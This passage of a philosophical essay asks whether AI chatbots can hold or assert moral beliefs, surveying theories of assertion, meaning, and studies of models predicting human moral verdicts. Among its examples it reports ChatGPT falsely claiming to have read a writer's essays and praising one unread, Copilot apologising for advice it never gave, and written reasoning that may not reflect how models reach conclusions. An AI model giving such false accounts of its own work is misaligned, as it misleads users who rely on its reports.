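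Robert Brandom instead holds that someone who asserts a claim commits to it and has to justify it if challenged. In a passage that Schlangen (2025) quotes, Brandom describes this commitment as "a certain social status", which a community creates by treating people as committed. A speaker can therefore be committed to a claim they never believed, much as someone who signs a contract without reading it is bound by its terms.

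A third group of philosophers defines assertion by a rule. Timothy Williamson's rule is that one must assert only what one knows. Knowing something normally includes believing it, so a speaker who follows the rule believes what they assert. Someone who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, though an improper one. *Assertion is Weak* defends the less demanding rule that one should say what one believes. If the rule required only truth, a speaker could follow it by luck without believing anything.

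On all these accounts, a speaker can assert that the landlord acts wrongly without believing it. Only a sincere assertion would show belief.

### Butlin and Viebahn's two conditions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if it meets two conditions. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

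Base models fail the first condition because the only function of their outputs is to be probable. A model may meet it if developers have fine-tuned it for correctness or for "groundedness" (keeping to what its sources support), at least for answers that raters can check.

The second condition comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and that human ratings during post-training might make a model sensitive to what people think of its credibility. But they see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots. It would probably be bad for a chatbot only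 if the chatbot were conscious or cared about something in itself or its surroundings.

To show why this matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that the users have sanctioned it or that it was asserting temperatures.

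Toddlers may fail the second condition too. A toddler asked about their day might say "zoo!", but Williams and Bayne see no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a child that young. They call both toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters", meaning speakers that have only some features of assertion or have them only partly. The thermometer has too few of these features to qualify, since it can't explain or defend a reading. Williams and Bayne also think chatbots may understand moral concepts fairly well, because concepts such as "wrong" depend less on the senses than "red" does.

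If assertion comes in degrees, a system that defends its verdict on the landlord, and withdraws it on learning that the flats are unsafe, is closer to asserting it than one that does neither. But arguing well doesn't answer Butlin and Viebahn's objection, because a system could do that and still have nothing to lose if it is wrong.

### Reputation, retraining and memory

If a model gives bad housing advice, residents may stop using it, and its developer will lose money. That is a sanction on the developer, but it would be a sanction on the model only if being used less were bad for the model.

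Retraining affects the model directly, but on Butlin and Viebahn's view it is no more a sanction than recalibrating the thermometer, unless the model has interests. Retraining an agent built to get families housed fairly could defeat its aim by replacing it. But changing a guided missile's target also defeats its aim, and nobody thinks this is bad for the missile. To argue that the agent has interests because it has an aim, one would need a reason to think that it cares about its aim in a way the missile doesn't.

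Memory would make it easier to hold a system accountable for what it has said. *Beyond Bullshit* describes a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an answer from the other day had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and wanted to make things right, although the conversation contained no earlier answer. A system with a reliable record could check whether it had given the advice and become more cautious about similar questions. The record would make the system more sensitive to its credibility, but would not by itself make losing credibility bad for the system.

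If beliefs belong to a single conversation, as Chalmers suggests, the speaker may be gone before anyone discovers the mistake. Residents could sanction only something that lasts, such as a persona or an agent with a continuing memory.

Researchers can at least test whether a system behaves as though it had something at stake. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) proposes behavioural tests for norms in groups of AI agents, and a way to investigate the stakes behind a norm. It distinguishes stakes that come from the prompt from emulated stakes that a system inherits through training. In the landlord's town, researchers might tell a system that the council will replace it after three bad verdicts. They could compare its behaviour after this warning with any caution it already showed, perhaps because the people whose writing it learned from cared about their own reputations. If the warning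 made the system more careful, this would show that it responds to the stakes, but not that being replaced would be bad for it.

### Speaking for someone else

When a machine says something, a person or an organisation may be making an assertion through it, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Williams and Bayne recount an example from Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour and is responsible for what she says. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes.

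Butlin and Viebahn accept that AI systems can produce proxy assertions for people, but they distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads from a script only passes on another person's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom has to work out what the principal (the person or body they speak for) would say. Such a spokesperson can be seen as making assertions about what the principal believes, and so has to meet the usual requirements for assertion.

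A spokesperson with this freedom is much like a pure predictor. Suppose the council uses a model to answer tenants' letters, and the model writes that the landlord is acting wrongly. If it has correctly worked out the council's view, it has done its job, and the moral belief is the council's. It could do the job equally well for a council that approved of the refusals.

Proxy assertion is less plausible when a resident asks a general-purpose chatbot the question at home. Nobody at the company that runs it has considered the landlord, and the company may not want to take a position. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* argues that a provider should be liable for a chatbot's advice whenever a human adviser would be. Even if it should, liability doesn't mean that the provider holds the view, just as a bus company may have to pay for a mistake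 that its driver made.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also argues that treating chatbots as proxies for their owners leaves a gap, because assertions and promises create commitments and entitlements between particular people. If a neighbour tells a tenant that the landlord is in the wrong, the tenant can go back to that neighbour and ask why. If a company's chatbot says the same thing, the company could compensate a tenant who relied on it, but the company may have no reasons of its own to give for the verdict.

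### Do the words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. These intentions can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about meaning, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

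According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing comparable happens in a language model. It breaks text into fragments that often aren't meaningful units, gives each fragment a number, and learns which fragments tend to follow which. They argue that we attribute "ersatz meaning" to its outputs by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. The pretence is useful because it lets us learn from the outputs, for example that a bat is a flying mammal.

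Their argument has a consequence for moral words such as "wrong," which can mean morally wrong or, in Hare's inverted-commas use, condemned by other people. If only the speaker's intentions could determine which meaning applies, and a model has no intentions, then its "wrong" would have neither meaning definitely, and the model would be neither condemning the landlord nor reporting that others do.

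The weak point in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is their claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way for both of its senses. The model does start with the same number for both, but later stages of processing combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the internal state for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the one in a sentence about cricket. This difference doesn't prove that the model intends anything, but it removes one of their reasons for denying that a model could have even an implicit intention to use one sense and not the other. Another reply is that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves what Carson meant, while a language model produces new text that no author intended.

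Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that words need intentions behind them to be meaningful. They think meaning requires little, and that chatbots' words can have it because social conventions give words their meanings. People, too, sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can't accuse a chatbot of making things up unless its sentences mean something that could be true or false. They leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by its words. So the sentence "The refusals are wrong" can be a meaningful condemnation even if the system that produced it isn't condemning anyone.

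Mallory accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but holds that they are meaningful within a game of make-believe. An actor in a play can stab Caesar with a banana because the audience treats it as a dagger, regardless of what the farmer grew it for. We can also learn real facts through make-believe. If someone tells us that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is.

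We can confirm where Crotone is by looking at a map, but we have no similar way to confirm that a landlord acts wrongly. A resident might still learn from the make-believe by considering the chatbot's reasons, as readers learn from a character in a novel. The resident would then be the one with the moral belief. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot's ability to speak and a calculator's. That view is hard to accept for a system that can explain its verdict and revise it when someone points out a mistake.

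### Giving one's word

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) denies that a model can assert anything, even if its sentences are meaningful and mostly true, because it can't give its word. Almotahari takes assertion to be a particular way of passing on knowledge. When it goes well, the speaker cares about getting things right for the listener. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect, and defines it as a disposition to give the listener's conversational goal proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.

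If someone shows us discursive respect, we owe them the same. If I walk off while you are trying to answer my question, I owe you an explanation or an apology. But if I close the browser while a chatbot is replying, I owe it nothing. Almotahari concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, and that without it they can't be cooperative speakers and can't assert anything.

This argument infers what a system is disposed to do from what we owe it, but a system might reliably take a tenant's goals into account without being the sort of thing we can treat unfairly. Almotahari accepts that we sometimes have discursive respect for young children without their owing it to us. This is because children differ from us cognitively, so we act as their caretakers. But a difference in vulnerability might also make this respect one-sided. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no discursive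 respect because disrespect can't harm them. Like Butlin and Viebahn's argument, this one depends on whether anything can be bad for the system.

Almotahari allows that present models may have many beliefs, including knowledge of the world. So a system might believe that the landlord acts wrongly but be unable to assert it, in which case the assertion-based test would miss the belief.

Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models can't have beliefs on some common views of belief. Some philosophers deny that belief has norms. Others hold that it has a norm, such as that one should believe only what is true, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. A third group, the normativists, gives the norm more force. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either of the last two views is right, the structure of models prevents them from having attitudes like beliefs or intentions.

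The conclusion depends on belief having a norm, which is disputed. Schnurr (2017) argues in *The Unruly Mind* against the theory that belief is essentially normative. Expressivists can't easily avoid Hernandez Flowerman's argument by saying that moral judgements aren't beliefs. Some of them identify moral judgements with plans, which are close to intentions, and Hernandez Flowerman also denies that models have intentions.

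### "It is wrong, but I don't believe it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", even though both parts could be true. If assertion expresses belief, the speaker expresses a belief and then denies having it. Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows gives another explanation. Nobody can know both parts, because anyone who knows that it's raining also believes it, which makes the second part false.

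"The refusals are wrong, but I don't believe they are" sounds just as odd, but "Most people call the refusals wrong, but I don't believe they are" makes sense. The first sentence can therefore help to reveal an inverted-commas use of "wrong". For a pure predictor, it would mean only that some group condemns the refusals and that the system doesn't believe they are wrong, which is true.

People rarely write such sentences, so a model trained on text will rarely produce them, and checking whether it avoids them isn't enough. It is more useful to see what the model does after it comes close to one. A chatbot might say that the refusals are wrong and add that, as an AI, it has no beliefs. If someone points out the tension, it might withdraw the verdict, drop the disclaimer, or explain that it was only reporting what people think. Researchers should also try this with plain facts. If the chatbot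 adds the same disclaimer after saying that Paris is the capital of France, the disclaimer isn't evidence about its moral views in particular.

If expressivism is right, nobody can sincerely say "The refusals are wrong" without disapproving of them. The closest parallel to Moore's sentence would then be "It is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it at all". Patrick, the amoralist, seems to say roughly this, and externalists find nothing absurd in it. Moore's original wording would still be odd for an expressivist who uses "belief" in Sinclair's minimal sense, because a minimal belief is whatever state a sincere assertion expresses.

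Expressivism is also a problem for Butlin and Viebahn's first condition. If moral sentences don't describe anything, they may have no descriptive function even when people say them. Then either the objecting residents aren't asserting that the landlord acts wrongly, or moral assertion needs a different condition. Sinclair's view that moral judgements both describe and direct would avoid the problem. Otherwise, a different condition might be that a system's moral sentences have the function of expressing its attitudes or influencing people's attitudes.

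Stone and Stojnić discuss a similar problem with words of praise. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. Both "stunning" and "wrong" normally express the speaker's own judgement. Calling an essay "stunning" also normally implies that the speaker has read it, whereas people can condemn a landlord they have only heard about. Because of what these words ordinarily mean, a system that uses either one can seem to have made a judgement when it hasn't.

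### Is the test circular?

A sincere assertion is usually defined as one that the speaker believes. So we cannot use sincere assertion to test whether a system believes that the landlord acts wrongly, because we would need to know what it believes before we could tell whether its assertion was sincere.

A defender can reply that people can observe whether a speaker keeps its commitments without first deciding what it believes. According to Williams and Bayne, we expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Residents could record whether the system did these things over a year of disputes. *In Search of Machine Normativity* similarly defines norms by behaviour and leaves the mechanism open until researchers have found one.

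This avoids the circle, but the record would show commitment without establishing belief. A good barrister defends a client's case, explains it, keeps it consistent and drops points that fail, without necessarily believing the client is innocent. A pure predictor could do the same by predicting what a committed speaker would say next.

We usually judge whether a barrister believes what they argue by what they do outside the courtroom. If the system tells tenants that the refusals are wrong but drafts them without protest when the landlord asks, its condemnation looks like advocacy. If it also tells the landlord that they are wrong, at the risk of losing the account, it looks more sincere, provided that the developer hasn't instructed it to do so. But observers who look for this behavior are using functionalist or interpretationist evidence. They can use the assertion-based test to identify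 which commitments to watch, but the test can't establish sincerity by itself.

### When a system denies having moral views

A chatbot may answer the question about the landlord by saying that it is a language model and has no moral views. In May 2023, a reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns* quoted a similar stock reply, in which ChatGPT said that, "as a large language model", it could not hope to understand human motivations well enough to give advice.

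If developers reward a model for denying that it has moral beliefs, it will tend to deny them whether or not it has any. Suppose that, after such training, models with and without moral beliefs would both deny having them 95% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the system had moral beliefs should still think so after hearing the denial. The same is true if developers instead reward warm declarations of conscience, and both kinds of model say 95% of the time that they find the acts they refuse to do deeply wrong.

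Guinzburg's conversation shows that models also produce false claims about what they have done. When she asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her essays, the reply was, "I am actually reading them—every word." According to Stone and Stojnić, it had not read any of them. Guinzburg could expose the false claim because ChatGPT quoted lines she had never written. A false claim to hold moral views would be harder to expose, since there is no text to compare it with.

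Developers could test how much a model's statements about whether it has moral views indicate what it believes by training two copies of the model. They would reward one for denying that it has moral views and the other for claiming to have them, without rewarding any particular verdict or action. They would then compare how the copies judge the landlord, advise the families and respond to a request for the next refusal letter. If the copies differed only in what they said about themselves, neither the denial nor the claim would be evidence about their moral beliefs.

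## Can accurate prediction of human verdicts amount to holding them?

A chatbot's claim to have moral views is hard to check, but researchers can check its predictions of other people's views against surveys. The best models have become very good at these predictions. Suppose a system could predict exactly who in any group would condemn any act, and how strongly. Would it still have no moral beliefs?

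### How accurate the predictions are

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 of 555 combinations of act and place on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each combination, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. Of three later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

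The comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues consider it fair because they think judging whether something is appropriate largely means estimating a shared norm. That is plausible for chewing gum in church, but a resident who objects to the landlord isn't making a poor estimate of the town's opinion, even though this measure would rank the objectors as the worst predictors.

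*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' moral ratings of 144 scenarios with those of 727 Americans. The models' correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Predictions about other countries and about individuals were much less accurate. On 36 questions about family values in 32 countries, GPT-4.1's estimates of national averages correlated with the real ones at 0.60. When Llama 3.3 70B answered on behalf of particular people, given their age, religion and other details, its answers correlated with their real ones at 0.28.

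Dillion and colleagues also asked each model to rate the same scenario 500 times. The spread of these ratings was a poor guide to how much people disagreed. The GPT models estimated this disagreement better when the researchers asked them directly to describe the range of human answers. This difference might mean that the models distinguish giving a verdict from forecasting other people's, but they could also be pure predictors that report roughly the average when asked for their own rating.

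Accuracy on familiar scenarios may also overstate how well a model predicts human verdicts. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios, changing a word or two, sometimes only a letter, to alter the meaning greatly. On a scale from −4 to 4, people rated campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. It also rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shave him" almost as harshly as doing it "to shame him". On average, rewording moved the human ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

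Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded scenarios confused people, such as one about rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten". When they allowed for people's confusion and disagreement, the increase in the models' error on the reworded scenarios fell from 1.08 points to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. The four models also did well on 72 clearer rewordings, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. This is a good reply for the tree scenario, but the one about rightfully convicted prisoners is clear. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, probably responded to the familiar wording. It failed at prediction as well as at moral judgement, so its failure has no bearing on what better predictions would amount to.

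A model can also predict people's verdict on an act without sharing the view of the act that led them to it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a physician who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Like people, all five models rated the physician's character higher when the physician reported the fraud. But people did not think the physician who reported it had a stronger wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards the colleague. Every model rated the reporting physician's wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and none raised its rating of hostility as much as people did.

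This difference suggests that a model can predict people's conclusions without reproducing the thinking that led to them. It doesn't show that the models lack moral beliefs, since two residents can both condemn the landlord while disagreeing about whether the motive is prejudice or greed.

### Did Delphi describe or prescribe?

Well before chatbots became common, people argued about whether a machine was predicting verdicts or giving them. In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an act, and Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The researchers had trained it on about 1.7 million judgements, most of them from crowdworkers.

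Delphi handled many everyday cases well but made startling mistakes. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes several from the developers' paper. Delphi labeled torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but labeled it as okay "if others don't see it". It labeled genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs".

Delphi's developers called their project descriptive ethics, meaning that it modelled the judgements people make and did not tell anyone how to live. Critics, including Zeerak Talat and colleagues, replied that a machine that answers "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) notes another objection from Talat's group, that the crowdworkers did not represent the people such a system might affect.

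Delphi's developers and critics were partly talking about different things. The developers were right that they had trained Delphi to match people's answers, and the critics were right that "it's wrong" is not a sentence about crowdworkers. Neither point settles what Delphi's internal states were about, and its mistakes don't settle this either. Its verdict on genocide is appalling as a moral judgement, but it is equally bad as a prediction, since hardly any crowdworker would have agreed with it.

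### The argument from shared error

A system could predict people's moral verdicts perfectly without taking any position on whether those verdicts are right. A moral belief is such a position, so prediction alone does not seem to amount to holding the verdicts.

*Discerning What Matters* supports this conclusion with a comparison to arithmetic. Many people think that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat this error, and we wouldn't call it competent at arithmetic. If most people said that 12 divided by a half is 6, it would answer 6 too, while a system that divided correctly would answer 24 and lose a point on a test of prediction. Similarly, a system trained to match the verdicts of slave owners would lose points whenever it objected to slavery.

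If a group can be wrong, then predicting its verdict differs from judging whether the verdict is right. This holds even without an answer key for ethics, which Snoswell and colleagues doubt anyone could produce, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems.

Making the same errors as people is not in itself evidence that a system lacks beliefs. A pupil who answers 6 because he thinks dividing makes numbers smaller has a mistaken belief about division, and residents who think the refusals are proper also have a moral belief. The predictor instead answers 6 because it expects people to say 6.

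Skill at prediction also doesn't rule out belief. A good teacher can predict which pupils will answer 6 while knowing that the answer is 24. So although the argument shows that a system can predict verdicts without holding any, a system that predicts them may still have moral beliefs. Prediction might involve moral belief or lead to it in at least five ways.

### If "wrong" is about people's reactions

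The argument from shared error assumes that an act's wrongness is distinct from people's reactions to it. Some metaethical views deny this. On a simple form of relativism, to call an act wrong is to say that one's own group disapproves of it. Ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952, holds that an act is wrong if an impartial observer who knew all the non-moral facts and could imagine them vividly would disapprove of it. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. His theory concerns value, but a similar account of wrongness is easy to construct.

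If one of these views is true, some predictions about people's reactions have moral content, depending on which people are reacting and under what conditions.

| View | Whose reaction matters | Under what conditions | Prediction with moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relativism | The speaker's own group | As they are now | "My group disapproves of the refusals" |
| Ideal observer theory | Anyone who meets the conditions | Full information, vivid imagination, no favourites | "An ideal observer would disapprove of the refusals" |
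| A Lewis-style theory | The speaker and people like the speaker | Fullest imaginative acquaintance | "We would disapprove of the refusals if we fully imagined them" |

The estimate that 80% of the town approves therefore has moral content only under simple relativism, and only if the system belongs to the town. It is hard to say whether an AI system belongs with the residents, its developers, everyone whose writing it learned from, or no group at all. Snoswell and colleagues point out that even within one group, different ways of combining individual judgements give different results. Simple relativism also implies that the 20% who object are mistaken as long as they remain a minority, which is the main reason few philosophers accept it.

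The other two views allow the minority to be right, since residents who fully imagined being turned away might stop approving. But the accuracy researchers have measured so far is of little use here, because surveys record what people currently think. A system could predict those opinions perfectly and still fail to predict what the same people would think if they were impartial and well informed. Firth's critic Richard Brandt also argued that two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still disagree, leaving no single reaction to predict. If we added the condition that the observers must be fair, predicting their reaction would require already knowing what is fair.

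Lewis's theory raises a further difficulty because it is about what *we* would value. A pure predictor might know what people would value, but it would not think of them as "we", because that would require being disposed to value things as they do.

The best objection to this route applies to all three views. Even if wrongness consists in certain reactions, thinking about those reactions need not be the same as thinking that an act is wrong. Water is H2O, yet people believed there was water in their wells long before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Similarly, a system might believe that an ideal observer would disapprove of the refusals without believing that they are wrong, unless "wrong" *means* what such an observer would disapprove of. Firth intended his theory as an account of meaning, but people seem able to think that something is wrong without having such an observer in mind.

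### Forming a verdict in order to predict it

We often predict what others will conclude by thinking about the same question ourselves. Jane Heal, one of the philosophers who developed the simulation theory of mind in the 1980s, pointed out that we don't need a theory of how other people calculate to predict their answer to a sum. We do the sum and expect them to get the same result. A resident who wonders what a fair-minded neighbour will think of the landlord may likewise consider the refusals, conclude that they are wrong, and expect the neighbour to agree.

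If an AI system predicts verdicts in this way, it must form a verdict before it can predict one. Its prediction then shows that it can judge acts, just as correctly predicting the answers to a hundred new sums suggests that someone did the arithmetic.

But a system might not hold the verdicts it forms to make predictions. To predict what the approving residents will say, a simulator has to imagine sharing their prejudice, and will then conclude that the refusals are acceptable. To predict what the objectors will say, it has to reach the opposite verdict. If every verdict formed this way counted as a belief, the simulator would believe both. People who simulate others keep the results separate from their own opinions, but a system might produce such results and have no opinions of its own.

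Alvin Goldman, another simulation theorist, observed that people often fail to set their own attitudes fully aside when they imagine someone else's. This suggests a test. Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of people in three towns condemn the refusals, and a system predicts 30%, 60% and 85%. If its errors on many other acts also leaned towards its own verdict on each act, that would be some evidence that it starts from a view of its own. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the system could make the same errors if condemnation of an act were more common in its training text than among people.

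We also don't know that language models predict by simulation. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalize to texts with similar wording rather than to situations with a similar meaning. The better results on clear rewordings are evidence against a general version of that claim. Still, a model can predict verdicts from regularities such as "people usually condemn discrimination more when the victims have children". A forecaster could use such regularities without judging whether the discrimination is wrong.

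### Taking people's word for it

A system may treat human verdicts as evidence and form its own belief by deferring to them. People do this too. In an example by the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend whether eating meat is wrong. The friend says it is, and Eleanor believes this without thinking further about why.

Deferring to a large group can be very reliable. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses the theorem to argue that systems could learn reliable moral judgement from crowds, as long as the training cases are easy. It criticises the *Moral Machine*, which gathered verdicts on trolley problems, for using cases that are too hard.

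The theorem also shows when deference goes badly. If each of the 101 people has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Residents who share a prejudice judge the landlord less reliably than chance, and their judgments are far from independent because they learned the prejudice from one another. To defer sensibly, a system must therefore estimate how well a group judges this kind of case.

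Unlike a pure predictor, a deferring system infers "it is wrong" from "most of these people condemn it". The deferring system may do this so regularly that its predictions and verdicts always match. We could still tell them apart by giving the system a reason to distrust the group, as in the double dissociation.

The main difficulty is that the system must already be able to think that an act is wrong before it can treat a verdict as evidence that it is. Deference can give it reasons for such a thought, but perhaps not the ability to have it. A defender can reply that we rely on other people for concepts as well as conclusions. In an example by Tyler Burge, a man who doesn't know that arthritis affects only the joints tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false, but it is still about arthritis, because he uses the word as a member of a community that knows what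 it means and he is willing to be corrected.

The reply works only if the system uses "wrong" as the speakers around it do, and not in Hare's inverted-commas sense of "what people call wrong". Burge's patient would change his mind about his thigh if the doctor explained what arthritis was, and would then worry about some other disease. A comparable system would accept correction about what wrongness is, for instance that popularity doesn't excuse an act, and then reconsider the landlord's case. If it does, deference is the clearest way for a predictor to acquire moral beliefs, though the prediction is then only the system's evidence for the belief.

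### When predictions govern conduct

Suppose developers build an agent that declines any task it predicts more than half of some group would condemn. The agent's predictions then restrain it in some of the ways a conscience would. It drafts the landlord's letters if the group is the townspeople, of whom 20% object to the refusals, but declines if the group is a panel of which 90% would object.

An agent can act on predictions of public opinion without holding a moral belief. The resident who obeys public opinion only from fear of disapproval acts on such predictions but has no moral belief about the landlord. Some internalists and expressivists might still see it as progress when an agent acts on its predictions instead of only noting them.

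The expressivist Simon Blackburn suggests a way to describe what that resident lacks. Someone who really disapproves of cruelty to dogs also disapproves of it in an imagined situation where everybody, themselves included, approves of it. This lets an expressivist explain why the wrongness of cruelty doesn't seem to depend on anyone's attitudes. We could ask the agent now whether it should draft the letters if the whole panel came to agree with the landlord next year. If its predictions alone govern its conduct, it would say yes. An agent with a settled attitude against the refusals would say no, and wouldn't draft the letters if the panel did change its mind.

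A defender could say that the agent has exactly one moral belief, that one ought to do what the panel would approve of, and that its verdict on the landlord follows from this belief and its prediction. Some people do hold such beliefs about a religious authority or a democratic majority. But this belief is about acts, and the agent's design doesn't guarantee that the agent holds it. We would expect an agent with this belief to think that other agents ought to obey the panel too, even if the panel didn't mind being ignored. An agent that only follows a rule about its own tasks need not have any view of what others should do.

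*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* does not support the idea that accurately predicting human verdicts can amount to holding them, because the models' stated decisions did not follow their predictions of what people do. However, the study did not test predictions of people's verdicts.

### Learning as children do

Small children seem to learn morality partly by anticipating how others will react. A toddler reaches for a sibling's toy, looks at a parent's face and stops. If a child can come to hold moral beliefs by learning to predict a parent's frown, perhaps a model can do so by learning to predict human writing.

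Nobody can name the day a child stops merely expecting a frown for taking a toy and starts to think that taking it is wrong. The comparison with a child is another reason to avoid the redescription fallacy, which here means inferring from a system's training in prediction that it only predicts.

But children do come to treat some rules differently from others. Elliot Turiel and other psychologists asked children whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even at three or four, many children say that hitting would still be wrong but talking at snack time would be fine. Later researchers dispute how sharp this distinction is and whether children everywhere draw it. Still, a child who says hitting would be wrong even then isn't just predicting the teacher's reaction, because the question is about a teacher who doesn't mind.

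A language model could give the same answers because it has read about these studies. Researchers would need to ask about unfamiliar acts and remove every likely source of disapproval, not only the teacher's. Even then, the model might only be predicting what the researcher would say.

Children also have sources of moral learning other than prediction. They know what it is like to be hit, and they often become distressed when another child cries. Expecting a frown may only direct their attention to something they can already care about. If so, the same lessons might not produce moral beliefs in a system that had nothing comparable. This will worry internalists more than it worries people who think a moral belief requires no feeling.

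### Predicting one's own verdict

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) distinguishes two ways a person can ask what they believe, and the distinction helps with all five routes. They can look for evidence about themselves, as a psychologist would, or make up their mind by considering the matter itself. When people are asked whether they believe it will rain, they normally think about the clouds and not about their own psychology.

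It is possible to predict a verdict accurately without holding it. Moran describes someone in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she believes a certain person betrayed her. Yet when she considers whether that person did betray her, she may conclude that they did not. She can then report the belief as a fact about herself without being able to endorse it.

A pure predictor has only the first way of answering. It can forecast what the town will say about the landlord, and it can forecast what it will itself say by the same method. But its own verdict can't rest on that forecast alone, because whether it predicts "wrong" or "acceptable", giving the predicted answer makes the forecast correct. To choose between the two, the system would have to use something else, such as another group's opinion or what happened to the families.

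Residents who consider what happened to the families are making up their minds in Moran's sense. They need not do this consciously or slowly, and most probably saw at once that the refusals were wrong. It counts as making up their minds because the question they answer is about the landlord and their answer settles what they think.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer appear to do something similar. A model may list the harm to the families and the landlord's motive, then conclude that the refusals are wrong, but the list may not have produced the conclusion. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes work by Samway and colleagues on 640 versions of the trolley problem. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models gave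 lofty justifications for choices that fit much cruder reasoning. People also invent reasons after the fact, so these findings don't show that models never make up their minds, but they do mean we can't take a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its conclusion.

### Does a moral belief need good grounds?

In recent work on testing AI systems, researchers look for more than correct verdicts. In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, May and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle to testing for competence is what they call the facsimile problem. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the problem is that evaluators can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing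 patterns from its training data.

Haas and colleagues propose changing one detail of a case at a time to see which details change the model's verdict. In examples UAB reports, lying to one's spouse is usually bad but fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. They also want to test models on cases too unfamiliar to have been memorised, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother.

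*Discerning What Matters* shows why unfamiliar cases are important. In its first experiment, nearly 600 people compared answers that six models and ordinary people had given to published moral scenarios. No model did worse than the human answers on any of five skills. The second experiment used new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and three of the six models did worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. The reported scores imply that the judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of relevant facts to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

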